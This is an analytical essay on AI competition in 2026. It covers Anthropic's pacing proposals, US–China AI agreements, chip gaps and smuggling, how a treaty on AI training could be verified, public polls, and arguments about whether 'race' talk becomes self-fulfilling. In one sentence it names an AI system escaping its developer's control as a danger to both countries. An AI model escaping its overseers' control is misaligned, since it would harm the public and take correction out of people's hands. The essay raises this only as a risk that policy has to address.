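If companies are trapped by competition, we would expect them to give up little alone and accept much more when their rivals have to do the same. Anthropic has done roughly that. It waits 14 days and wants the law to require 60 to 90. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, pacing and a limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Parekh's summary, testers could block training inside the company as well as a release. Anthropic's support for rules that would also bind it makes it more believable that companies are trapped, especially if that support lasts until Congress is about to pass them.

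Karpf is more suspicious, because a company in first place, preparing to sell shares, was proposing that everyone slow down. If all companies wait equally long, the leader keeps its lead, and a rich company can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a small one. The details of Amodei's proposal fit this explanation less well. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller ones could catch up. He also wants to leave states free to pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports both positions. A company that mainly wanted favourable rules would more likely ask for one weak federal law that overrode state laws and protected it from lawsuits.

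Anthropic and OpenAI have partly answered Sacks's dare. Anthropic slowed down somewhat before any law required it, and OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Neither company has published enough for outsiders to work out how much the delay hurt its competitive position. A delay can also benefit the company. Anthropic says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which it had reason to do even if it cared only about profit.

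Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Rivalry could plausibly improve safety this way, since the companies compete for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Mowshowitz also objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic pushes others to go faster as well as to be safer. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively.

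The practices that spread this way are probably those that barely slow a company down, such as publishing safety research or letting in evaluators. But when a company delays a model, rivals that don't do the same gain time. Companies would be cooperating on speed if one delayed a model and another delayed its own in return. OpenAI's pause followed an accident, and Anthropic presented its delay as its own voluntary step, so neither looks like a response to the other's restraint. In January, Anthropic is due to decide whether to start pretraining or wait longer. If it waits and no other company does, its founders will face the same argument that led them to abandon the pledge to pause.

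## How governments have behaved in the AI competition

A government can pass a law that slows every AI company in the country at once, which no company can do alone. But governments have rivals too. If the argument about races is right, we should expect the United States and China to put speed ahead of caution, try to hold each other back, and refuse any limit that the other could evade. In 2026 they did some of this, but they also reached a few agreements, and President Trump's reasons for refusing to go further did not suggest that he felt trapped in a race.

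### What the two presidents agreed

China's foreign ministry (2026), in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, lists the results of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, which include tariff cuts. The seventh item creates a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting in November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House used almost the same words but wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

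A communication channel between the American and Chinese governments could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose AI agents run by a Chinese company broke into an American power company's network without being told to. American officials could ask Beijing what happened before deciding how to respond. The channel would not affect how fast either country develops AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

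The day after Xi's visit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared fears about AI to global warming and other supposed hoaxes. He also ruled out working with Beijing on AI, saying he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot".

Trump's officials kept negotiating with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that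 neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. In it, Xi urges both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The presidents may well have agreed in private, but it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other side has described. The rule would go further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

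A promise to keep humans involved is also hard to check, and a country might have reasons to break it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. It suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

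### What China says it wants

Chinese officials have asked for more cooperation than Trump has. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that Xi and Trump had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). In July 2025, the Chinese government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai.

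China does not commit to developing AI more slowly in any of these statements. A country that is behind also has a reason to favour rules that would restrain the leader, whether or not it is worried about safety. The statements are therefore weak evidence of what limits China would accept on its own companies.

China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for AI use by people and businesses, including more than 90% adoption of some kinds of AI by 2030, but no date for building the world's most capable system. Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In 2024, by contrast, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. If Rendall and his co-authors are right, American officials resemble the British ministers of 1909, who were racing partly against ships that Germany was not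 building. But we can't be sure of a secretive government's aims from its published plans, and Chinese leaders could change course if they came to believe the United States was about to win.

### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). China has plenty of energy for data centres, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

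A 14-fold gap in computing power is large, but it matters less if developers keep learning to do more with the same chips. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the smaller site could do in about two years and five months what the larger one can do today. If it falls by 90% each year, that would take about 14 months. The leader would still be ahead by then, but the follower would have abilities that had seemed dangerous when the leader first had them.

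Comparing two sites is also a poor way to estimate the two countries' totals. A company can spread its work over several data centres, and Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries. In November, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, from the company's second tier. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own supply, and he thought its chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

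American chip sales to China fit the race argument poorly. A government that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to sell useful chips to its rival, but the Trump administration approved H200 exports in December 2025 and asked for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of the sales argue that China will stay dependent on American technology if it can keep buying it. Export restrictions can reduce that dependence by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. If China becomes self-sufficient in chips, the United States will lose its best means of slowing China down or enforcing an agreement.

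Smuggling further weakens the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the scale of the smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

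### Why the leader may not use its lead to be careful

A long lead ought to make it easier for a country to be cautious, as it does in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. A country that is 12 months ahead can spend six of them on safety and still finish first. Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion, that a country with a big lead has no reason to cooperate. This has several possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

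He may not think AI poses much danger. A leader who regards the danger as a hoax sees nothing to gain from a pause, even if his lead is safe. Rendall and his co-authors also quote him as writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this may see every month of its lead as valuable in itself. Bessent has described that lead as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

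Nobody can measure a lead in AI well. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often don't measure what they are meant to. A government that thinks it is 12 months ahead but might be only three months ahead could reasonably refuse to give up six months of its lead. The same uncertainty could make both sides think they would win a war.

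The lead over China also belongs to the country rather than to any one company. Leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, so a company that slowed down for six months would fall behind its American rivals long before it fell behind China. Only the government can let all of them slow down together. Trump has instead left safety to the companies, in an accord that Basu says makes self-regulation Washington's answer to AI safety failures.

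### American companies and Chinese models

While the US government tries to stay ahead of China in AI, many American companies are building on Chinese models. The Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this trend on 20 November 2026. The Record described the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Startups and large companies are adopting models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. These models are cheap, easy to customise and capable. The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the company that makes Cursor, a tool for programmers.

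The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

Each company's choice to use a Chinese model makes commercial sense. Suppose a startup can run its customer service on an American model for $1 million a year or on a Chinese one for $200,000. If it chooses the American model and its competitors don't, it has $800,000 less than they do to spend on attracting customers. Any harm to national security falls mostly on other people, which makes it an externality. Competition between American firms therefore works against their government's rivalry with China, even if no company wants the country to depend on Chinese technology.

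The seriousness of this dependence turns on what China could do with it. A country that supplies gas can cut it off, but Beijing can't take back a model that a company has already downloaded. The danger would come from hidden flaws in the model, or from needing later versions that the developer might stop releasing. The warning about years also seems too strong for some uses. A company that sends ordinary questions to a model can often switch to another in days, but one that has retrained a model on its own data and built its products around it would have much more to redo. The chairs' second proposal addresses the cause better than a ban would, because a cheap American model would remove the reason to choose a Chinese one.

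American export controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to give their models away. A developer that is short of chips can't easily serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but if it gives its model away, those customers can run it on their own hardware. This is only one possible motive, since giving models away also attracts programmers and publicity.

### A state asks for a pause

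In the dispute over cryptography, a government agency asked AI companies to slow down, a reversal of the usual positions. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

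They answered on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for disclosing such findings carefully but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The history of public-key encryption supports her. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, worked it out in secret by 1973. American academics invented it independently and published it within a few years, and the British did not reveal that they had been first until 1997.

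Her argument is stronger for research on defences than for research on attacks. Replacing a weak cipher in banks, phones and power stations takes years, so if only two companies know how to break it, a six-month delay before anyone else finds out could help a lot. But if a rival state is close to the same discovery, a pause would leave defenders unaware of a weakness the rival can use. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging which situation applies. It protects American communications, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and a weakness that only it and a few researchers know about is useful for that work.

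### A developer refuses the military

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disputed the limits the company had set on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025 and was supplying the models for classified work. It ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

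In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept his terms. He threatened that if it refused, he would either compel it under a law on wartime production or label it a "supply chain risk", a term usually meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was essential and the other that it was dangerous. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

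Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard a few days earlier. It is not clear whether OpenAI supplied exactly what Anthropic had refused. Its contract allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said that it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic.

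The episode supports the claim that a single developer's refusal achieves little when its customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic lost the business and the military still got capable AI. But the refusal had some effect, since OpenAI might not have promised as much if Anthropic had not made those two limits a public issue.

Competition with China does not explain why the government reacted so strongly. The Defense Department said it had no interest in either use that Anthropic ruled out, and in November, by Bessent's account, Trump agreed with Xi to keep humans involved in major military actions. The government evidently objected less to the limits than to letting a supplier set them. That is a reasonable concern for an elected government, but the government could have bought from another supplier without punishing Anthropic.

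### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement to limit AI would require knowing how many advanced chips each country has, what it is training on them, and what its companies do with a model before releasing it.

Outsiders are best placed to answer the first question. Few factories can make the best chips, so inspectors could record the chips as they leave. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity from outside. A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. In 2025 Nvidia built software that lets customers locate their chips this way, but using it was optional.

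An invented limit shows how many missing chips would matter. The computing power that goes into a training run is

number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a country has a hidden stock of chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40% of that speed, and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

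| Hidden chips | Time needed to break the limit | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 140,000 | 3 weeks | 196 megawatts |

Inspectors could tolerate losing track of 1,000 chips, but not as many as Grunewald and Fist think smugglers took into China in 2024, although a site that used 196 megawatts would be easy to notice. The difficult case is a number in between, where a cheat would need less than a year and no more electricity than many ordinary data centres use. The limit would also have to fall over time. If the computing power developers need for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, about 1,100 chips could do the work of 10,000 after two years.

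Checking what happens on declared chips is harder. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of the model's training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the record produces the snapshots. This could catch a secret training run without inspectors taking away a copy of the model, provided they work on equipment that both sides trust. The method works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does when it serves customers.

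*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could eventually combine six fairly independent kinds of checks, including security features in chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and interviews or protection for whistleblowers. If one check missed cheating, another might catch it. But many of these tools do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

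Internal use may be the hardest to verify. If both countries adopted a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successors, an inspector would have to tell whether the people using the model were improving its safety or its capabilities, and those can look the same from outside. Evaluators who work inside a company could probably tell, and American companies have begun to let them in. But no government is likely to let a rival's evaluators watch its best AI researchers at work. Neutral inspectors might help, though both sides would have to trust them to keep secrets worth billions of dollars.

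### Whether rivals could agree

People who think rivalry rules out a serious agreement can cite most of this record as evidence. The leading country does not want an agreement, and the other may want one because it is behind. Each accuses the other of dangerous behaviour, and neither could be sure that the other had no hidden chips. A country that believed its rival could gain lasting dominance by cheating for a few months would be unlikely to rely on inspections that might take a year to detect it.

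The case for agreement begins with dangers that do not depend on who wins. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm both countries, and so could a terrorist who used AI to make a disease. Winning may also be worth less than it seems. Rendall and his co-authors cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If they are right, a country gives up little by slowing down, because it could not have won lasting dominance. This reasoning fails if a lead of a few months could be decisive, and nobody knows whether it could.

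Rivals have also built up agreements gradually. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit missiles until 1972. In May, Fudan University (2026) similarly described the prospects for Chinese–American cooperation on AI as promising over the long term. But the hotline did not cause the later treaty, and nine years is a long time in AI. The steps China and the United States have taken so far have also required them to give up almost nothing, as one would expect of governments that intend to keep racing but want to avoid an accidental war.

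The United States has not offered China a stronger agreement, so the record of 2026 does not show that one is impossible. Trump told reporters that he did not want to slow down; he did not say he would if Xi did the same. That was one leader's judgement of the dangers and rewards. A president who judged them differently would face the same rival and the same chips, but could at least propose a limit and see how Beijing replied.

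Some of the work doesn't have to wait for such a president. Either country could pay for tools to check chips and training runs, and test them on its own companies first. Rendall and his co-authors want the United States to improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation, and the work it does alone would not require it to trust China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. With little effort, they could make their existing agreement more useful by publishing the rule on military decisions in both languages and saying which incidents each side must report.

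## What people want and whether they think AI can be stopped

A president who proposed a limit on AI would start with the support of most Americans. In late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, AP-NORC polled 2,140 US adults on the speed of AI development in their country. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% chose "about right", according to the Associated Press's coverage of the poll (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Majorities in both parties thought it too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so.

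Earlier polls had similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of respondents in February said "too quickly". Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Excluding those people, the figure would be 75%, compared with 65% in the September poll, but the two polls differ too much to show that people had become less worried. In a YouGov survey (2026) that ended on 1 June, Republicans (66%) were almost as likely as Democrats (71%) to say AI was advancing too quickly.

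Poll wording can raise measured support for slowing AI. *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (AURN News, 2025) reports that in May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". That wording combines going slowly with getting it right, which few people would oppose.

People can also tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Some people presumably want both, and they didn't have to choose. Pollsters could learn more by asking, much as Bursztyn and his colleagues did about TikTok, whether the United States should slow AI down if China doesn't, and whether it should if China does. People who answered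 no to the first question and yes to the second would be describing a coordination failure, while those who answered yes to both would support slowing down whatever China did.

Pollsters ask about trust in regulators more often than about whether anyone could slow AI. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none that companies would develop it responsibly. Some of these people may think that regulating AI is impossible, but others may just think the government is incompetent or too close to the companies. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes the public as seeing AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", but people can expect AI to expand without thinking that nobody could prevent it.

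Comparable figures from China are scarce. In a 2024 Ipsos survey quoted in Stanford's AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The question wasn't about how fast AI should be developed, and Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the country as a whole. They may also hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. If the difference is real, Chinese leaders face less pressure at home to slow down than American leaders do.

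### Voting on data centres

On 3 November 2026, people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Because these votes had consequences, they are better evidence than a poll of how people will act, but they are weaker evidence of what people think about AI. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* gives opponents' reasons as utility bills, water use and air pollution. A Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* also suggests money matters a lot. In that poll, 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it.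 Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. A developer that paid for its own power might therefore win back some voters without changing anyone's mind about AI. The places that voted were also unusual, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where somebody has organised to put it there.

Towns have power over data centres because developers need land, water and permits, but they have much less power over how many the country ends up with. Suppose ten towns each refuse a data centre, and developers build nine of the ten somewhere else. Every local campaign has succeeded, but the national total has fallen by only one. Each refusal also makes the remaining sites more valuable, so a developer may offer the next town more money to accept. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, each new member gave the remaining countries more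 reason to join.

Enough refusals could still slow AI. Developers would have to use worse sites, farther from power lines, and would lose months looking for them. A statewide rule would be harder to avoid than a town's, and a national one harder still, though companies could then build abroad. Voters may also lose the power they have, because state legislatures can often override local planning rules.

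### The genie in the Senate

People who think nobody can stop AI have little reason to try, so the belief may help make itself true. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this belief in six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted short passages from 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three ideas, which senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve the nation's values by building it.

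William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", saying that anyone could get the algorithms and send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. When some experts called for a pause, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, replied, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. Leach argues that assuming AI can't be stopped makes legislators' jobs easier, since they don't have to solve a problem they can't affect.

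Dally's point was true of published algorithms, but not of the advanced chips that his company sold and the government was already restricting. Leach also notices that industry witnesses called AI inevitable while warning that strict rules would hold it back. The two claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that somebody would build AI but American rules could determine who. In that case their argument was about competition, and senators could have asked for evidence about the competitors.

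Leach's method can't show how much the belief mattered. Leach picks out representative quotations without counting the senators who disagreed, and some senators may have thought AI was unstoppable before any witness said so. Leach also goes too far in writing that neither Blumenthal nor OpenAI's Sam Altman would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. At the first hearing Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a plan that included licensing. Congress did not adopt the plan, but Blumenthal was willing to propose rules even though he doubted that a pause would happen.

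The governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable in their policy papers, according to a study cited in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). Oldenburg and Papyshev think that people who warn of human extinction do the same. But their example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants countries to halt or strictly regulate AI development, which it would have little reason to campaign for if it thought AI was inevitable.

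### What someone has to believe to be certain

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that anyone who expects AGI to arrive and transform society has to accept that intelligence doesn't need a biological brain, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The last assumption fails if new obstacles appear faster than people can overcome them. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable, and not merely likely, has to be sure of all three.

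The record of such forecasts should make people less confident both that growth will continue and that it will level off. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal production that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72%. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

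Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. AI's progress since they wrote has made the sceptics' position harder to defend, but this conclusion doesn't depend on the sceptics being right. It does conflate two beliefs, though: that rivals will build AGI regardless, and that the first to succeed will gain something the others can't get back. The pressure comes from holding both, because a company that was certain AGI would arrive but didn't mind coming second would have no reason to hurry.

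### Whether talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of describing AI as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. They worried that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration.

The two-firm game shows how talk could start a race. When a disaster would cost each firm 50, a firm should be Careful if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will be. Suppose both firms put that chance at 50%, so both are Careful and each can expect 5. Lobbyists then persuade them that the chance is only 20%. Both go Fast, which confirms their new beliefs, and each can now expect −3.25. Such talk would change nothing if a disaster cost 20, because both firms would go Fast anyway, or if it cost 80,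 because both would still be Careful.

Talk can also make the prize look bigger. If the lobbyists convinced both firms that winning was worth 20 rather than 10, a loss of 50 from a disaster would no longer deter either firm. The stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance would no longer be enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 version of the warning is mainly about the prize. He called the story of a race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become self-fulfilling.

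Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives evidence that the story is at least exaggerated. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they have invested far less than American companies.

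The article also shows how useful the story of a race with China has been in policy arguments. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic has used the race to argue for restricting chip exports, and Nvidia has used it to argue against restricting them. Since people use the same race to support opposite conclusions, some of them probably had other reasons for their positions. That doesn't make the story false, but American companies would still be racing each other if China had no AI industry.

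There is little direct evidence that talk of a race changes a rival's behaviour. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, reported second-hand, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument depends on.

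The Cold War offers a larger example. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up a large force of its own over the following decade. The false belief helped start the American build-up, which continued after the belief was corrected. By then the air force, the manufacturers and many politicians had their own reasons to continue.

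### Telling a constraint from a belief

Dafoe worries about the opposite mistake of giving people what he called, on 80,000 Hours, a "naive model of what's possible". In the example of the ten towns, developers offset nine-tenths of the campaigners' effect on the national total by moving elsewhere. If the campaigners wanted to slow AI, they might have achieved more by spending the same money and time on a state law. This is a reason to find out how strongly a system resists change, but it doesn't justify assuming that the resistance is overwhelming.

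One way to test whether competitive pressure is real is to watch what happens to companies that ignore it. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If it loses customers and researchers to faster rivals, the pressure was real. If little happens, the company had more freedom than it thought, though a six-week delay may be too short to show much about the effects of a longer one.

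Researchers could also change what people believe while leaving their incentives alone. They could show a random half of a group of officials what China's plans say about general AI, then ask everyone how much they support limits on American companies. A large difference between the halves would suggest that mistaken beliefs were reducing support for limits. If there was no difference, the officials might be responding to a danger that published plans can't rule out, or they might want to win for other reasons. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, for example, carried on after learning that Germany had no bomb.

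### Conflicting wishes and unequal power

Most Americans could want slower AI and not get it, even if competition weren't forcing anyone to move fast. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees, describes a coordination failure, but investors who profit from speed may be happy with the result, as may patients waiting for a new drug. If so, people disagree about how fast AI should move, the public isn't getting its way, and an agreement between competitors to slow down would not be in everyone's interest.

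One person can also have conflicting wishes. A majority of American adults use chatbots, according to the University of Georgia's article, and their use helps to pay for the next model. Someone who cancelled a subscription in protest would lose a useful tool without noticeably slowing AI development. This resembles the students' situation with TikTok, except that many chatbot users might still want the tool if everyone else gave it up.

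The AI industry and the voters who want slower AI have unequal political power. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Voters who want slower AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Even a widely held opinion can have little effect if it doesn't influence how people vote.

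If this is the main problem, a treaty with China would not solve it. Voters would need candidates who disagreed about AI, or a direct vote on the question. The data-centre measures gave them a direct vote, and they mostly got the result they wanted, but towns can't vote on how fast OpenAI or Anthropic trains its next model.
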